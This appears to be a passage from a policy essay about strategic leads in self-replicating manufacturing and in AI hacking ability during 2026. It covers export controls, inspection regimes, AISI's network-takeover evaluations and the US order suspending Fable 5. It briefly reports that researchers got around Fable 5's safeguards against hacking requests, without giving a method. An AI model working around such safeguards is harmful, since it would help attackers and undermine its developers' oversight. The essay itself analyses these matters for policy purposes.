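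Rebels do have some advantages, since they can choose when and where to attack, and they may want to make a country ungovernable rather than govern it. Sharing designs openly therefore seems likely to give small groups more power to destroy, with much less effect on their power to rule. Myanmar's 3D-printed guns are a mild example, because they helped people start a rebellion but didn't give them a way to counter air strikes.

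### Secrecy, export controls and restricted factories

If A kept its designs secret, it would lose sales and the help of outsiders who might find faults. Secrecy would also increase the risk of a coup within A, and it would last only until the first serious leak. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the UK's AI Security Institute calls the open release of model weights "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", but also lists benefits such as privacy and lower cost. A replicator's escape would be just as hard to reverse.

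Keeping designs secret in one country also achieves little if another country publishes its own. The strongest open-weight models are overwhelmingly Chinese. In July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House accused Chinese companies of improperly training on American models' answers and hinted at sanctions or a ban on American firms using Chinese models. Within days, 235 companies signed a letter against restricting open models.

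A government can instead control an input while letting the design spread. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, though it has changed the rules several times. Such controls can work because very few companies make these products. They also reduce those companies' sales, cause disputes with allies and give China a strong reason to develop its own supply. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* reports that the Chinese company Zhipu trained its GLM-5 model entirely on Huawei chips. One model doesn't prove that Huawei can make enough chips to replace American ones, but it shows that the controls have not kept Chinese companies from training competitive models.

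Export controls on parts would work against self-replicating factories only while the factories still needed them. A might keep closure below 100% on purpose, so that every machine required a chip that only A made. Anyone who copied the machine would then need a substitute, and finding one could take a long time if the part was complicated.

Chris Phoenix and Treder, who founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, wanted to build the restriction into the machine. Treder considers a ban on molecular manufacturing unworkable and thinks that leaving it unregulated would lead to disaster. *Small Machines, Big Choices* (Treder and Phoenix) suggests that the dangers may require some form of international regulation. Under their proposal, people would get restricted nanofactories, desktop machines that could make approved products but not weapons or unrestricted factories. The computer scientist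 Ralph Merkle had a related idea he called the broadcast architecture. His replicators would contain no complete plan and would act only on instructions from a central computer, so a stolen one would be useless by itself.

Restricted nanofactories would let poor countries have cheap goods without getting cheap weapons. But the restriction would have to hold almost perfectly. If people owned 100 million nanofactories and the restriction failed on one in ten million, ten would be unrestricted, and each could make more. Someone would also have to approve every new product. Strict checks would delay useful medicines and tools, while lax ones might miss a weapon that could be assembled from several harmless parts.

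Whoever ran the system would presumably keep some unrestricted machines. If A alone ran it, restricted nanofactories could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one, because B's people would have A's machines but could never make everything A could.

### Finding a hidden factory

All of these controls require a way to catch people who get around them. The closest existing model is the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safeguards system. Inspectors check a country's records of its nuclear material, seal containers, install cameras and take samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work. For the most sensitive material, they aim to detect a diversion within about a month.

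Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran part of a secret weapons programme at a site that IAEA inspectors regularly visited. They missed it because they checked only what Iraq had declared. The IAEA afterwards sought wider powers of access, but it gets them only where governments agree. Intelligence agencies can often find nuclear programmes too, because the programmes are large and need unusual materials. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that American intelligence followed even South Africa's small covert programme in reasonable detail.

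Treder expects molecular manufacturing to be much harder to track. Self-replicating machines might run on common metals or carbon and ordinary electricity, so there would be no equivalent of fissile material to count unless they needed a rare part.

A growing number of hidden machines would leave some trace. If each machine used one kilowatt and the number doubled every month, one machine would become 4,096 after a year, using as much electricity as about 3,400 American homes. An electricity company would notice that much use in a warehouse. But a group could stop after five months with 32 machines, which the company might not notice, and a state could hide thousands among its legal factories.

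The doubling time also determines how often inspectors must visit. If the number of machines doubled yearly, annual visits to large sites might be enough, since a hidden machine would need ten years to become about 1,000. If it doubled monthly, even the IAEA's one-month detection goal would allow a hidden stock to double before anyone noticed. Inspectors would then need continuous data from electricity meters, sales of raw materials and the machines' own production records. To catch small groups as well as states, they would need these data from workshops and homes too.

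An authority that knew what everyone was making and could switch off anyone's factory would have a good deal of governing power, even if it had never defeated an army. It could do this to anyone who disobeyed, including people who depended on the machine for food or medicine. It would also have less need to send police officers to people's doors, a need that still limits automated control today. Treder and Phoenix list "worldwide oppressive governance" among the dangers of molecular manufacturing.

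B would have good reason to refuse inspectors who answered only to A. Stalin refused international control when the United States proposed it while keeping its own atomic bombs. Joint control would be easier to accept, but if every member could veto enforcement, a member that cheated could use monthly doubling to multiply its weapons while the others argued. Monitoring only large sites and scarce parts would leave people much more privacy. This would be safest if factories were slow and still depended on outside suppliers, because inspectors would have years to find a machine they had missed.

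## What has the 2026 lead in AI hacking ability brought its holders?

A lead in self-replicating manufacturing is still hypothetical, but two American AI companies have led in another dual-use capability since April 2026. Their models can find software flaws and use them to break into computer networks. Engineers who repair flaws and spies who exploit them both need to find them first.

### How far ahead they were

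The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network to test such models. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. By May a newer version had finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

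OpenAI matched the first version of Mythos Preview within weeks. Chinese developers were further behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

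In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model with a lead of four to seven months can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. The gap was probably larger just after April, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the earlier trend. The two Chinese models had only matched American models from before that jump, and AISI warned that it could not use its estimate to predict how soon open models would make the same jump.

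The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones. AISI gave the models access to it at the start, nobody was defending it, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended networks once it was inside. How it would do against a defence ministry with alert staff is unknown.

### Repairing software first

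Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which could use it to find flaws in their software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Seven months later, in November, Bloomberg's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reported that Anthropic was still keeping the model out of general release. OpenAI also restricted access to GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities. On 1 September it classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its own safety framework, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

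AISI describes the period before open models catch up with the leading ones as time for defenders to prepare. The ability to attack loses much of its value once others have it too, but repairs to software remain useful. A lead of a few months can therefore bring a lasting benefit if people fix the flaws in time.

Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026), citing Anthropic's figures, reports that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the programme's first month and that software makers had repaired fewer than 1% of them. A month is a short time for repairs, but the backlog kept growing. E&E News' *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws* quotes Michael Duffy, the US government's acting chief information security officer, as saying that unrepaired flaws were piling up higher than ever before. AI had made it much faster to find flaws, but organisations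 still had to test and install each repair, often on old machines.

Hurried repairs also did damage. In October AI tools found a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, and many sites went offline while their owners dealt with it. In mid-November outages hit American banks, air travel, Microsoft and an internal National Security Agency (NSA) network. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI That Caused*, relays a report that bank executives and NSA officials blamed a rush of security updates to fix flaws that AI had found. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* accepts this explanation for the banks and the NSA, but attributes other outages that week to faulty equipment and routine malfunctions. Homeland security secretary Markwayne Mullin said he was 98% certain that the outages were not a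 cyberattack.

The two senators quoted in *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) still thought the country was losing ground. VandeHei and Allen (2026) say in *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* that both promoters and critics of AI expect such disruption to become a normal part of life.

Defensive use also does little to strengthen the United States against China. The flaws were in every major operating system and web browser, and people in China use many of these too. When an American company publishes a fix, Chinese users can install it, and American spies can then no longer use the flaw against them. A government that wanted to get the most coercive power from the lead would have kept many of these flaws secret.

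### No known use against another state

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a government using Mythos or Astra in a military or intelligence operation, or of diplomats using the lead to win a concession. Federal agencies got access to Mythos 5, Mythos Preview's successor, but none has said it used the model for spying.

The publicly known attackers used models that were easier to get. The US Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in February to break into poorly protected devices. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

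This lead would also be hard to use as a threat. If State A told State B that it could shut down B's power grid, B would want proof, and the proof might show B which flaw to repair. A would face the same difficulty if it had secretly found B's missile launchers. Hacking is better suited to stealing information or launching a surprise attack, because neither requires the victim to know about it beforehand.

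### How the government switched off Fable 5

In June the US government showed that it could cut off users' access to the companies' models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

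Late on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use either model, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported the next day.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that such a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It later said that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's test. If that is right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did not deny them this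 particular ability. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gave a different account, saying the company had been unwilling to deal with the government's concerns.

The legal basis was new. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, Lutnick relied on two powers:

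- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review raises the question of whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. The second power concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied his order to foreigners from every country.

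Members of Congress questioned the order within a week, asking in a letter whether the department had followed the interagency process that the first law requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada also sued, but the government lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them.

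The government restored access to Anthropic's models in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that safeguards were good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. On 30 June, the government lifted the controls on Fable 5.

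By then Anthropic had trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also stops harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised to let government experts test its most advanced models before release, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

### A company's power against its state's

Christiano expected that a dominant AI firm would be more likely to lose its assets by force than to seize anyone else's. The Fable 5 order was much milder than a seizure, but it fits that expectation. Anthropic was worth nearly a trillion dollars and had one of the world's most capable hacking models, yet it shut down its newest products within hours of receiving the order by letter. It depended on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so defying the government would have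 been very expensive. The government may also have gained influence over other companies. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

The government has found it harder to direct Anthropic than to stop it. When the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon punished it but isn't known to have got what it wanted. This fits Schelling's point that brute force can't achieve anything that requires collaboration. Officials can order a company to turn a model off, but building a better one requires its engineers to cooperate.

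The 18-day stoppage also used up roughly a tenth of the United States' lead of four to seven months. For the first two weeks, American organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to protect their networks could not use it either. The order could work only because the models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. The government could not have recalled the weights if the company had published them.

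The episode is weak evidence about what would happen in a more serious conflict, because Anthropic chose to obey and wanted good relations with the government. The government also withdrew the order before any court had decided whether it was legal.

### The followers by the end of the year

If the lag of four to seven months had continued, open Chinese models would have matched the first version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Two later tests suggest they had at least come close to some of the leading American models.

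The Israeli company A Security planted 14 flaws in each of several web applications built to test AI models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. GLM 5.3 was the only model to find every flaw at least once over three runs. But A Security didn't test any of Anthropic's models, and finding flaws in one kind of program is a narrower skill than taking over a network.

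The other test, by the company Vals, used simulated corporate networks. A DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks and OpenAI's restricted Daybreak model completed 81%, according to *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a secondhand report on the Russian technology site The Geek. Neither test used AISI's network, so they can't show whether an open model could now finish that network's 32 steps.

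Meanwhile, American developers had moved on. Anthropic now sells a later model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, to the public.

China has begun to restrict its own models too. In October its commerce ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson report that since then Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive abilities of new models, and Alibaba has released its latest Qwen model without the weights.

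Public tests may therefore start to understate what Chinese developers can do. If both governments keep their best hacking models within their own countries, China could catch up with the United States while other countries fall further behind both.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to use the American lead to make AI safer. He argues that American companies should slow down for this purpose, but by no more than their lead over China allows. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and American policy seemed to imply that a larger lead was always better.

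### Secret successes and fast copying

The public record probably understates how useful the lead was for attack. Companies announce the flaws they repair, and the public notices when a bank's website goes down. A spy agency that used Mythos to read a rival's diplomatic messages would keep quiet about it, and the rival might never find out. The lack of any known military or diplomatic gain is therefore only weak evidence that there was none. The companies holding the lead also mostly wanted to sell software and prevent attacks, and a state set on coercion might have used the same months differently.

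Software is also much easier to copy than factories. Anyone with enough chips can download an open model and run it the same day. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 cost about half as much to run on its simulated network as the American models it was catching up with. A state that stole the design of a robot factory would still have to build the first machines and wait for those to build more.

Hacking tools can reach another country's computers in seconds, whereas manufactured weapons such as drones have to cross the ocean first. A lead in manufacturing might therefore be slower to use than a lead in hacking, though harder to copy.
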